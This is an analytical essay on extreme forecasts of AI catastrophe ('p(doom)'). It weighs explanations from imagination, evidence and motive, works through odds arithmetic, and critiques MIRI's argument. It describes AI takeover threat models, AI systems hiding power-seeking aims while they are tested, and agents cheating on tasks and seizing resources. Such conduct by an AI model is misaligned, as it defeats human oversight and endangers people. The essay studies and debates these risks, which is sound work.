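# Extreme forecasts of AI catastrophe: imagination, evidence or motive

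## The extreme forecasts and the explanations offered for them

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are estimates of the chance that advanced artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse or loss of control that proves permanent. People who work on AI usually call such an estimate a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Published estimates run from almost 0% to above 99%, and people who know the subject well are at both ends. A p(doom) above about 90% is a near-certain forecast, and one below about 1% is a near-zero forecast.

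### The range of stated forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, has put the chance of AI catastrophe at 99% and at 99.5%. The 99% figure appeared in a 2023 profile in TIME. The 99.5% figure appears at the start of a New York Times profile from September 2025, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted in part. The reporter gives it while recalling their first meeting with Yudkowsky, so it may be older than the article.

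Sources differ on the estimate given by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports it as 99%. The figure is 99.9% in the headline of a June 2026 VladTV interview, *AI Has a 99.9% Chance of Wiping Out Humanity*, and 99.99% in Scribner (2026), *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

Yann LeCun is at the other end. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was until recently Meta's chief AI scientist. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The figure of zero comes mostly from other people's descriptions of his view, such as Field's statement that he considers the probability "effectively zero". Scribner quotes LeCun himself as saying that any guess is a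 wild one and that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", so any figure drawn from his statement depends on the chance of nuclear war.

Many well-known forecasts fall between these. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, told CNN in August 2026 that the chance was 10% to 20%. Elon Musk has put it at about 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is a broader category than extinction.

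### The argument of September 2026

People in the field discussed these numbers mainly among themselves until 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), backed Coxon the same night. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", Hubinger wrote, putting the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed both posts and one from a colleague, Samuel Marks, who said that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Coxon's post soon passed 110 million views.

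A forecast a little above 10% is far from the extreme, and Hinton had been saying much the same for years. This one shocked people because it came from someone whose employer was building AI. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), observers saw the post, which came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a gaffe or deliberate "fear marketing". The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, also suspected "PR and marketing", as PinkNews reported in *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). Others objected to the number itself. Gold (2026) argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one.

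Some of the dispute confused two deadlines. Coxon had named the end of the decade without giving a probability, while Hubinger had given a probability for the ten years ending in 2036. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) combined these into a chance of more than 10% "by 2030", a much stronger claim than Hubinger had made.

### What the numbers are about

That slip is a small example of a general problem. A p(doom) means little without knowing the event, the deadline and the conditions the forecaster assumed, and the people who collect these figures often lack this information. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, keeps a *List of p(doom) values*, which warns that definitions vary and that the time horizon is often missing.

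Conditions do the most damage. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, distinguish p(doom), usually the chance of human extinction this century, from p(doom|TAI), the chance of extinction once transformative AI has arrived (AI that does every economically valuable task better than people). If only such AI could cause the extinction, the two are linked by a product:

p(doom) = p(TAI) × p(doom|TAI)

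Someone who thinks transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving this century, and that extinction is 90% likely if it does, has a p(doom) of 45%, but either the 90% or the 45% could appear in a headline.

The most famous near-certain forecast is conditional in this way. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, explains that they did not mean "complete certitude", but that people will die "with very high probability" if the international community does not intervene. Soares gives lower odds for a fixed period. According to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, he puts the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even.

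Forecasts also depend on which event people are asked about. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that September, expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. Christiano wrote that "most people could die" in that case. Permanent loss of control is an existential catastrophe but not extinction, so someone with these beliefs would give a lower number if asked only about extinction.

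Some forecasts still disagree even when they are put in the same terms. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock is part of a project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of disasters of various sizes. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that they put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Extinction would include those billion deaths, so the chance of extinction by 2036 must also be below 5% on their estimates. Hubinger's figure and theirs cannot both be right, and Soares's forecast is even further from theirs.

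### Odds, evidence and scoring

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one hypothesis over a rival. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose testers catch an AI system deceiving them, and this is three times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that is not. The odds of catastrophe then rise from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

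Odds also give a better sense of distance than percentages do. Going from 1% to 99% means going from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 99 to 1, a factor of 9,801. Nine observations like the one above would cover that distance if each were independent evidence. A forecaster can therefore reach near certainty without a single overwhelming proof, and can reach near zero the same way if the nine observations point in the other direction. Moving from 99% to 99.99%, the range of Yampolskiy's reported figures, takes about as much evidence as moving from 50% to 99%, although the change is less than one percentage point.

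We normally decide whether to trust a forecaster's probabilities by checking their calibration, or how well they match outcomes. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance of rain. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way, because extinction can happen at most once and would leave nobody to check them. Tetlock's usual method is to define the event, set a deadline and wait, which Harford drily calls "not wholly satisfactory" for extinction.

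How much we would learn by waiting depends on the forecast. Suppose one person gives extinction a 1% chance by 2036 and another gives it 10%. If humanity is still around then, the first had given that outcome a 99% probability and the second 90%, so the likelihood ratio between them is only 1.1, which is very weak evidence. Against somebody who had said 99%, the ratio would be 99. Dated, near-certain forecasts can therefore fail badly. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls Yudkowsky's failed claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". A forecast with no date, or one that applies only if nobody intervenes, is much harder to prove wrong. Forecasters can also be scored on smaller events of a similar kind. Tetlock's project includes losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, on the theory that these may carry information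 about larger ones.

### Three explanations, each usable in both directions

One explanation for extreme forecasts is limited imagination. Someone who pictures only a few ways an AI system or the society using it could go wrong may put the chance of catastrophe near zero, while someone who pictures only a few ways people could notice trouble, fight back or recover may put it near 100%. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2026) makes this criticism of the high forecasters: "Doomers seem to constantly be selling humanity short". He adds that they know nothing about how wars work.

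Or the forecaster may have read the evidence correctly, in which case their confidence needs no psychological explanation. Both camps say they have done so, sometimes while disagreeing about the same facts, when at most one of them can be right. For example, in July 2026 agents built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blames poor containment and says that the agents did what people had asked of them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of agents coordinating to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

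Another explanation is motive, which includes money, standing, group loyalty and comfort. It need not involve lying, since people engaged in motivated reasoning weigh arguments by how welcome the conclusions are, often without noticing. The motive most often suggested for high forecasts is that frightening talk sells AI. LeCun, who rejects those forecasts, thinks such talk has the opposite effect and calls it "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", but he still attributes it to a motive, the agenda of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with AI risk. The computer scientist Cal Newport also emphasizes belief more than money. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, his best guess is a Silicon Valley ideology of salvation through technology. Dismissals of the threat are explained by motive too. When LeCun called it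 "complete B.S." while working for Meta, PC Gamer remarked that one would expect as much from a company with such a stake in AI.

A fourth response is that the extreme forecasts need no explanation, because the numbers are noise that changes with the wording of the question. Hinton comes close to this view when he says of his own estimate that anyone who gives such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

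The explanations can also be true together. A motive can influence which scenarios a person imagines. And a person with a bad record and an obvious motive can be, as Shariatmadari puts it, "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". The correlation in Marks's remark about senior staff could reflect either evidence or motive, because senior people at an AI company see the most capable unreleased models and also have the most at stake in the company's value.

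To separate the explanations, one needs situations in which they predict different things.

| Situation | Limited imagination | Sound reading of the evidence | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone presents new scenarios | The forecast moves towards whatever the person had failed to picture | The forecast barely moves, because the person had already allowed for such scenarios | Only welcome scenarios move it |
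| The person's job, funding or circle changes | No effect | No effect | The forecast follows the incentive |
| The person forecasts other, checkable questions | Misses cluster on outcomes the person had not pictured | People at the correct extreme predict better than others | No gain in accuracy, and errors lean the convenient way |
| New observations arrive | Large jumps after surprises | Movement in either direction, in proportion to the likelihood ratio | Good news for the person's side counts, and bad news gets explained away |

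No single row is enough to tell the explanations apart. A forecaster who is unmoved by a new scenario may have considered it years ago or may not want to consider it. A change in outlook can be ambiguous too. Yoshua Bengio, the third winner of that Turing Award and long one of the most alarmed, said in January 2026 that new research had shifted his outlook "by a big margin" towards optimism (Goldman, 2026). Someone following the evidence should respond to new research, but this research was Bengio's own, and people tend to like their own solutions.

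The results of Field's larger survey also fit more than one explanation. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 answered. Their beliefs fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried were also the least familiar with the ideas behind the worry. Some 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. This could reflect limited imagination among the unworried, but people who find a danger implausible also have little reason to learn its vocabulary. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so a sceptic could attribute their worry to a lack of knowledge. Motive is another possible explanation, since safety researchers,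 whose careers depend on the danger being real, were the group most inclined to reject the idea that we can always switch off a misbehaving AI, though there were only about ten of them, most from a single fellowship programme.

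## The charge of limited imagination, made in both directions

LeCun made the best-known version of this charge at a press event in Paris in June 2023. He argued that people were anxious about AI because they struggled to imagine how a technology that did not exist yet could be safe. He compared this to asking in 1930, "How are you going to make a turbojet safe?" By his account, nobody had invented the turbojet then, and engineers later made it extremely reliable. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, also quotes his answer to the fear that engineers might fail: "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it".

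In *Yann LeCun*, a TIME interview from the same year, LeCun said Hinton and Bengio were among the researchers who "cannot imagine how to make those systems safe". To explain why this mistake is easy to make, he said that almost anyone can think of hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes real expertise. His own design would hard-wire an AI system's objectives so that it could not produce an output that broke its guardrails. He thought writing the guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* objects that designers would still have to do the hard part, which is getting the contents of the hard-wired module right, because the agent's behavior depends on them.

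The turbojet shows that people can be unable to describe a safety method that is later found. But LeCun picked the example knowing that turbojets had become safe. Someone could also have asked in 1930 how to make a hydrogen airship safe. Britain's R101 crashed and burned that October, and within a decade the airlines had given up on hydrogen.

LeCun attributes aviation's safety to "a process of iterative refinement" in slides quoted by *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*. TIME's editors added a note to the interview saying that this process had cost thousands of passengers their lives. It works when there are survivors to learn from the crash. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore prefer the comparison with a space rocket, which engineers can test only in conditions milder than a launch. UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) adds that about 30% of new rocket types explode on their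 first flight. Used as a base rate, that figure would support a forecast of 30%, not 99%. LeCun answers that nobody would put a thousand people on an untested transatlantic jet. So the two sides disagree about whether weaker systems can serve as test flights for stronger ones, which a better imagination would not settle.

### The charge three years later

LeCun remains confident. At the VivaTech conference in 2026, he dismissed doomsday scenarios by recalling that email had brought spam and scams and "we fixed those too", as French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* paraphrased him. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he expects AI systems to become better than people at solving individual research problems, and adds that "we will still be their boss". But his account of the people who disagree with him has changed. In his interview with Forlini, he talked about their "paranoia"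 and no longer about what they could not imagine.

LeCun's old charge of limited imagination would no longer fit Bengio or Hinton, since both now have proposed solutions. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, quotes Bengio describing his thinking three years earlier: "I had no notion of how we could fix the problem". LeCun had accused him of very nearly that. Bengio has since come up with "Scientist AI", a system that would answer questions truthfully and have no goals of its own. Hinton wants companies to give their models "maternal instincts", so that they treat people as their babies (Fortune, 2025). LeCun called this a simplified version of his own idea, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*.

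If Bengio and Hinton had worried mainly because they could not picture a fix, they should have worried less once they could. Bengio did become more optimistic in January, as the charge predicts. But by September 2026 he was again warning that humanity was "losing control" and that its destruction was one extreme possibility (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026). In November, CBS News published *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Hinton gave his 10% to 20% forecast a year after proposing maternal instincts as a fix.

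Part of the explanation is that a safe design doesn't help if nobody uses it, and Bengio says the leading companies are mostly building agents, the opposite of what he recommends. LeCun's "you just don't build it" has held up poorly on this point. Hubinger, for example, works at Anthropic despite the forecast he posted in September.

The proposed designs also contradict each other, so although Bengio and LeCun can both imagine a safe AI, at least one of them is wrong about what would make it safe. Bengio wants to remove goals because they could make a system dangerous. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes a post in which LeCun replied that his recommendation is "the exact opposite of Yoshua's" and that today's language models are unsafe precisely because they lack objectives.

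### The same charge from the other side

People who worry about AI complain that the unworried cannot picture how software would kill anyone. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* addresses readers who assume that a superintelligent AI would stay locked inside a computer. Some sceptics admit this difficulty. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, wrote in a letter, *Existential risk?*, that he could not see how AI would cause extinction, but he also set out to ask people who thought they could see how.

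Another complaint is that sceptics think of one route to disaster, refute it and stop. LeCun's remarks to TIME are open to this objection. He said that orangutans are clever but are not a social species and have no wish to dominate anybody, so intelligence does not bring a desire for power. Even if he is right, terrorists could still use AI, and automated armies could still fight wars. His argument does not even rule out an AI system that seeks power as a means to some other goal, which is what instrumental convergence predicts. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers says much the same about his own former dismissals, which he calls "layer-1 arguments", meaning arguments with well-known rejoinders.

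Marcus is harder to answer this way, because he grants for the sake of argument that machines are superintelligent, that they are trying to take over and that we cannot unplug them. He still asks how this would lead to the death of every human, and says he has never seen anyone from the worried camp address the question "with nuance and sophistication". He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt but finds it unconvincing.

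### The chess reply

Yudkowsky and others answer this kind of demand with an analogy to chess. "When you play chess against a grandmaster, you know you're going to lose", as *Just how good are modern chess computers?* puts it, but you can't name the moves that will beat you. If you could, you would be about as good as the grandmaster. By the same reasoning, if a superintelligence could defeat us, we should expect to be unable to say how.

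The novice's confidence comes from a long record of games. Chess players have Elo ratings, calculated from past results, and each 400 points of difference multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, who was rated about 1100, estimated the odds of beating the chess program Stockfish at one in a million, which corresponds to a gap of 2,400 points. titotal then played Stockfish with some of its pieces removed, to find out how large a handicap would make the match even. titotal lost every game when Stockfish gave up a knight. When it gave up a rook, Stockfish still won nearly every game and titotal won about 2%. titotal's win rate rose to about 50% when Stockfish gave up two bishops and about 90% when it gave up its queen.

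So a large enough head start beats skill. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* reached a similar conclusion by arithmetic. AlphaZero, a program rated around 3500, would play at about 1500 without its queen, and a grandmaster would easily beat it.

Both estimates concern programs that were not trained to play at a disadvantage. Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will find the best reply, which is a poor way to play an amateur when a queen down. LeelaQueenOdds, a version of the program Leela trained to start without its queen, relies on people making mistakes. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* describes almost always losing to it, and compares the experience to playing while tired: "I just keep blundering." The comparison with titotal is rough, because the two players may not be equally good, but the handicap that gave titotal a 90% win rate barely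 helped this player. If humanity's advantages over a superintelligence are armies, factories and the off switch, trials against systems that were never trained to overcome them will probably make humanity look safer than it is.

Some chess positions also can't be won with any amount of skill. The Spectator's *Man and machine* describes a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish rated its position against Leela as practically won. Leela had found a way to build a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that Stockfish's queen and rooks could not get through, and Stockfish spent the next 32 moves moving them around outside. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* recounts another case in which the computer predicted that extra pawns would win, but they did not. The chess reply therefore assumes that a winning line exists, which is a large part of what Marcus doubts.

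Chess also lacks the uncertainty of something like the weather. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of titotal's post, *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, points out that a much smarter person would still struggle to beat you at predicting next year's weather. With that much uncertainty, an advantage in intelligence may show only on average over a very long time, and perhaps not in a single struggle for world domination.

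A chess opponent is trying to win, but people disagree about whether an AI system would be. If it were trying to win, the outcome depended on skill and the position allowed a win, our failure to foresee its moves would be almost no evidence against its winning. The chess reply gives no reason to believe that any of these conditions holds.

### When a failed search is evidence

LeCun's turbojet argument and Yudkowsky's chess reply are much the same, because both men reject the inference that an outcome is improbable if nobody can see how it would happen. LeCun expects future engineers to find a design for safe AI, and Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to find a winning plan that leads to human extinction, though nobody can describe either yet.

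Sometimes this is a perfectly good inference. If you search a small table for your keys and don't find them, they are probably not on the table. If you glance into a warehouse and don't see them, you have learned very little. Let *d* be the probability that a search would find a way for X to happen, supposing there is one. If there is no way, the search will certainly come up empty (ignoring false alarms). The likelihood ratio for an empty search is then

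P(nothing found | a way exists) / P(nothing found | no way exists) = (1 − *d*) / 1 = 1 − *d*

Suppose the odds that a way exists start at 1 to 1. If the search had a 95% chance of finding it, finding nothing multiplies the odds by 0.05, and the probability falls from 50% to just under 5%. If the search had only a 10% chance, the probability falls to about 47%. Even if a way exists, it may never happen.

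So it matters who searched, how hard and whether anyone checked. LeCun remarks in his conversation with Manyika that researchers can fool themselves when nobody challenges their ideas. He was talking about secretive laboratories, but the point applies at least as well to one person trying to think of ways the world might end. A specialist's search counts for more, such as that of the scientist at RAND, an organisation that studies national security, who argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that wiping out humanity would not be easy for an AI. Even so, people looking for a superintelligence's best plan are limited by their own ability, much as those trying to work out in 2023 how to secure superintelligence were limited by not knowing how anyone would build it.

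LeCun's remark about the turbojet would break this tie only if routes to extinction were as easy to imagine as engine failures. If failures are easy to think of and reliable designs are hard, *d* is high for failures and low for designs. Not finding a route to extinction would then be good evidence against extinction, while not finding a safe design would be weak evidence against safety, so both results would favor LeCun. But a plan to defeat eight billion people who are resisting has to keep working when things go wrong, which makes it much more like a reliable turbojet than an engine that blows up by accident. If reliable designs are hard to think of, we should expect to be bad at thinking of such plans too.

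### A complete list of categories

Another response to limited imagination is to rely on it less. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) try to do this for omnicide, events that kill all or almost all humans. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and then left mathematical research for AI safety. They wrote the paper for people who hear that AI might cause extinction and ask, "But how?"

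To classify the scenarios, they first ask whether anyone or anything intended to kill and, if so, where the intention lay. This gives five categories, with one story for each.

| Where the intent to kill lies | The story |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy. Solar panels pay better than crops, and most people starve. |
| A state | Countries program their drone fleets to retaliate automatically, and a border violation escalates into a world war. |
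| An institution | Robotics companies fight their own governments. One releases a pathogen after vaccinating its staff. |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse the killing of all humans in a simulated world until the plan works. |
| The AI itself | An AI that runs social media steals a more general system and takes over with it. The machines later harvest people as raw material. |

Critch and Tsimerman call the categories exhaustive, which is true for omnicide because either there was an intent to kill or there wasn't. They deliberately leave out extinction through falling birth rates. The categories also omit a permanent loss of control that people survive, so they don't cover every existential catastrophe.

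The five categories cover every possible case of omnicide, but that doesn't show how likely omnicide is. If we assign each event to the first category it fits, as Critch and Tsimerman suggest, the chance of omnicide is the sum of the five chances, which could be 0.01% or 99%. The categories cover everything because they are broad enough to include events nobody has thought of yet. Within each category, we still have to imagine particular stories. Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities and do not present any of the stories as inevitable.

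The list is more useful as a record of which kinds of disaster someone has considered. A sceptic who has shown only that AI systems will never want to kill us has dealt with the last row but not the other four, though those four need not make up four-fifths of the risk. The list has no counterpart for safeguards. Critch and Tsimerman say that potential solutions "abound" but decided not to present any, so a forecaster who worked only from their paper would have five kinds of disaster to consider and nothing that might prevent them.

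### The unlisted remainder

Suppose a forecaster lists every failure mode they can think of, makes sure that none overlap, and gives them a total probability of 2%. The forecast also needs a figure for catastrophes that are not on the list. If this remainder is 0.1%, the total is 2.1%. A remainder of 2% gives a total of 4%, and a remainder of 20% gives 22%. The odds of catastrophe in the last case are about 13 times those in the first, although the list is the same. With the remainder at 20%, doubling every probability on the list would raise the total only from 22% to 24%.

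Someone who thinks that superintelligence will cause a catastrophe unless something prevents it might list every safeguard they can think of, such as a treaty, a technical breakthrough or a warning that frightens governments into acting, and give the list a 2% chance of saving us. That 2% doesn't include safeguards that nobody has thought of.

| Probability given to what is not on the list | Forecast of catastrophe from a 2% list of failure modes | Forecast of catastrophe from a 2% list of safeguards |
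|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 97.9% |
| 2% | 4% | 96% |
| 20% | 22% | 78% |

This second person can keep a near-certain forecast only by giving the unlisted safeguards a probability below 8%. Someone with a near-zero forecast whose listed failure modes total 0.5% has to keep the unlisted ones below another 0.5%. Both are claiming to have missed very little, and laboratory studies of omitted causes suggest that people are poor judges of how much they have missed.

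The two remainders can also offset each other. A forecaster whose listed failures imply a 2% chance of catastrophe might add 2% for unlisted failures, then decide that unlisted safeguards would stop half of these catastrophes, and end up back at 2%. Allowing for only one remainder pushes every forecast in the same direction, so forecasters who worry about the limits of their imagination need to allow for both.

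They cannot work out from the list how large either remainder should be. Aircraft engineers can at least count from accident records how many crashes had causes that were missing from earlier checklists, but nobody has such records for superintelligence.

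## The case that near-certain catastrophe follows from the evidence

A near-certain forecast of catastrophe needs a reason to expect that safeguards nobody has thought of yet won't turn up in time. Yudkowsky and Soares think they have one. Their book's thesis covers any superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *ai ethics if someone builds it will we all die*. They claim that people will lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), but not that safe superintelligence is impossible.

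Their institute, MIRI, published a shorter version of the case, *The Problem*, in February 2025. MIRI staff wrote the essay independently of the book, but its argument follows much the same steps. In it, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond aggressively and soon.

### What training puts into a system

The argument starts from how companies make AI systems. Engineers set up a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and run a procedure called gradient descent. For each batch of training text, this procedure works out how a small change in each parameter would have affected the network's score, then adjusts them all slightly to improve it. After enough rounds the network performs well, but nobody has written the rules it follows, and the engineers still can't explain why it makes a particular choice.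 MIRI calls such systems "grown", not designed. This part of the argument rests on observation, and MIRI can quote Hinton and researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind in support.

MIRI also expects superintelligent systems to have goals. In a conversation with Yudkowsky recorded in January 2025, Gowers mainly argued that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us. MIRI's idea of a goal doesn't require feelings. The chess program Stockfish, for example, pushes towards a win whatever its opponent does. MIRI expects any system that can finish long, difficult projects to push towards outcomes in much the same way, because a system that gave up at each obstacle wouldn't finish them. This argument is mostly theoretical, though companies are openly trying to build systems that persist.

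The next and much more contentious step is that developers may not get the motive they had in mind, because training rewards behavior and many different motives could produce the same behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to leave descendants, but it produced people who love ice cream and use contraception. A taste for sugar and fat once led people to nourishing food, but it leads them to junk food now that they can manufacture whatever tastes good. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI system to acquire similar stand-ins for what its developers wanted, and to pursue them in ways the developers didn't want once it has more power. They call its preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

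Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, quote that passage and answer that evolution is the wrong comparison. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. They also argue more broadly, as their title suggests, that no observation could refute the theory. On evolution, they point out that natural selection can change only the genome, which holds nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts the whole network directly, which they think makes it more like learning in a brain. They conclude that "you do get what you train for", in the way that a child who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to agree.

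Their comparison has its own weakness, because the child starts with a human brain, which evolution has equipped to absorb the morals of the people around it. A cat raised in the same house would not learn a moral view about charging interest. People also don't always act on their moral beliefs. Medieval merchants who accepted that usury was a sin still found ways to charge for loans.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that genomes and parameters differ in this way, but they think the difference makes matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement, they note that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. A complete guide to advantageous lying wouldn't fit in that space, so it was simpler for natural selection to produce people who really cared about their friends. Gradient descent has room for a vast number of separate habits of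 seeming friendly, so it is under less pressure to produce a real friend. They add that a system can predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk.

This is a reasonable defence of their conclusion, but it removes most of the support they had from evolution. If gradient descent would produce different minds even under the conditions that produced ours, human evolution is weak evidence about what it will produce when trained on human writing. Evolution still proves that an optimizing process can create a mind that doesn't share the process's target, but one example can't show that this happens nearly every time.

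*selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes another comparison. Breeders select animals for temperament in each generation, and dogs have mostly turned out to be fond of people. But no breeder has had to deal with a dog more intelligent than a human. Since the analogies suggest different conclusions, the best-supported claim is the modest one that developers can't yet check what motives they have produced. This justifies assigning a substantial probability to wrong aims, but not near certainty.

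### Why wrong aims would kill people

MIRI argues that very few wrong aims would lead a superintelligence to leave people alone, because a system with almost any aim would seek resources and remove rivals, a tendency called instrumental convergence. People use land, sunlight and energy that a superintelligence could use for something else, and they might build a second one that competed with it. A superintelligence could also kill everyone by accident, if its factories multiplied until their waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable. MIRI compares people to crabgrass on a construction site, and possible aims to lottery tickets, most of which lose.

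The lottery comparison assumes that training produces aims more or less at random. But training on human writing might produce some kinds of aims far more often than others, so we can't infer much from the number of possible aims without knowing which ones training tends to produce. This step therefore depends on how the dispute about training is resolved.

Even a system that wants power may not want all of it. In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc observes that a father needs some power to look after his children, but that more power isn't always worth the trouble. States also seek power and have conflicting aims, but they don't usually exterminate each other. Svarc was responding to *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026). They replied that they were sympathetic to the general point, but that states deter each other partly because each can seriously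 damage the other. People might be unable to seriously damage a superintelligence.

Christiano has also argued that an AI system might well be somewhat nice to people, as people are somewhat nice to animals. A system that controlled the universe could keep us all in comfort with a billionth of its resources. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that the system would have to care in exactly the right way, and they list ways it might not. It could grant everybody's wishes until someone wished for the end of humanity. It could decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, since they are the most numerous. Or it could hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever. Humanity survives in some of these examples, so they support a forecast of permanently losing control better than a forecast of extinction.

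The outcome in MIRI's own example of the horse also depends largely on whether the stronger party cares about the weaker one. Some economists' arguments suggest that a superintelligence would find it worthwhile to trade with us. MIRI replies that people stopped trading with horses once they had cars, and turned many of the surplus horses into glue. The horses that remain are alive largely because some people like them.

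### The contest and the single try

To show that a superintelligence would win, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI expects them to beat us with better technology, as a modern army would beat an 11th-century one. It concedes that experiments would still take time, but expects fast thinkers to find ways of doing fewer of them.

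The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's strongest argument is that we would probably have little chance against a superintelligence that wanted to defeat us, and wishes they had also defended some of their other assumptions. The argument is strong partly because MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, including military ones. That leaves doubt about whether anyone will build a system that fits the definition, and whether people will have noticed trouble with weaker systems first.

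Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect the weaker systems to help much. They describe a gap between "before", when an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried to kill us, so it must never try. Developers can run their tests before the gap, but their methods have to work on the first try after it. Good behavior in the tests is weak evidence, because a system that wanted power would also behave well while it had no chance of getting it. MIRI compares such tests to trying to find out whether someone would abuse power in real life by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

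Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be a sharp gap. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can see problems and correct them. They also say that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated the reply that progress might be slow. They tell a story about people who try to enslave unfriendly dragons. However slowly the dragons grow, once mature they will "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues object that because dragons don't exist, nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer.

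If AI systems ever become able to defeat humanity, there must be a first one that can, however gradual progress is. In that sense, the claim that there is only a single try is close to a matter of logic. But if that first system is only slightly better than one that almost could, its developers will already have seen a lot of relevant behavior, unless the earlier systems were hiding their aims.

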